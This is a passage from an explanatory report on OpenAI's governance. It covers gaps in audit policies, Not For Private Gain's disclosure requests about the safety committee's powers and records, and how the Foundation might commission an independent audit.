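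Audit laws, such as the one in Illinois, raise a similar issue, because an auditor who checks a company against its own published policy will examine the votes only if the policy mentions them. OpenAI now has two such policies, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer policy leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities under the Preparedness Framework. An auditor using the newer policy could find full compliance without examining how the advisory group reached its recommendations.

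The most detailed public demands for disclosure come from Not For Private Gain. It wants OpenAI to cover eight topics in the annual public report that the company promised California and Delaware, the first of which fell due around the end of October 2026. Several concern the safety committee directly:

- the contract's wording on which decisions count as "safety and security";
- the written consent of September 2024 that defines the committee's powers;
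- when and how the committee has halted or delayed a release, or required other safeguards;
- what the company told it about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack;
- what money, staff and access to technology it has, since all its members are part-time;
- whether its contractual rights would survive a public offering.

None of the eight requests covers vote totals, attendance, the quorum or the threshold, although the written consent may contain the last two. Without this information, a reader could learn that the committee had delayed a model but not whether the decision was valid or close. OpenAI is not known to have answered the requests. Christiano's later appointment partly meets the group's separate demand for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board.

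The Foundation could also commission an audit. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what those are. The auditor could therefore ask for the company's release records and compare them with the committee's minutes. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the auditor should have a contractual right to publish the findings.
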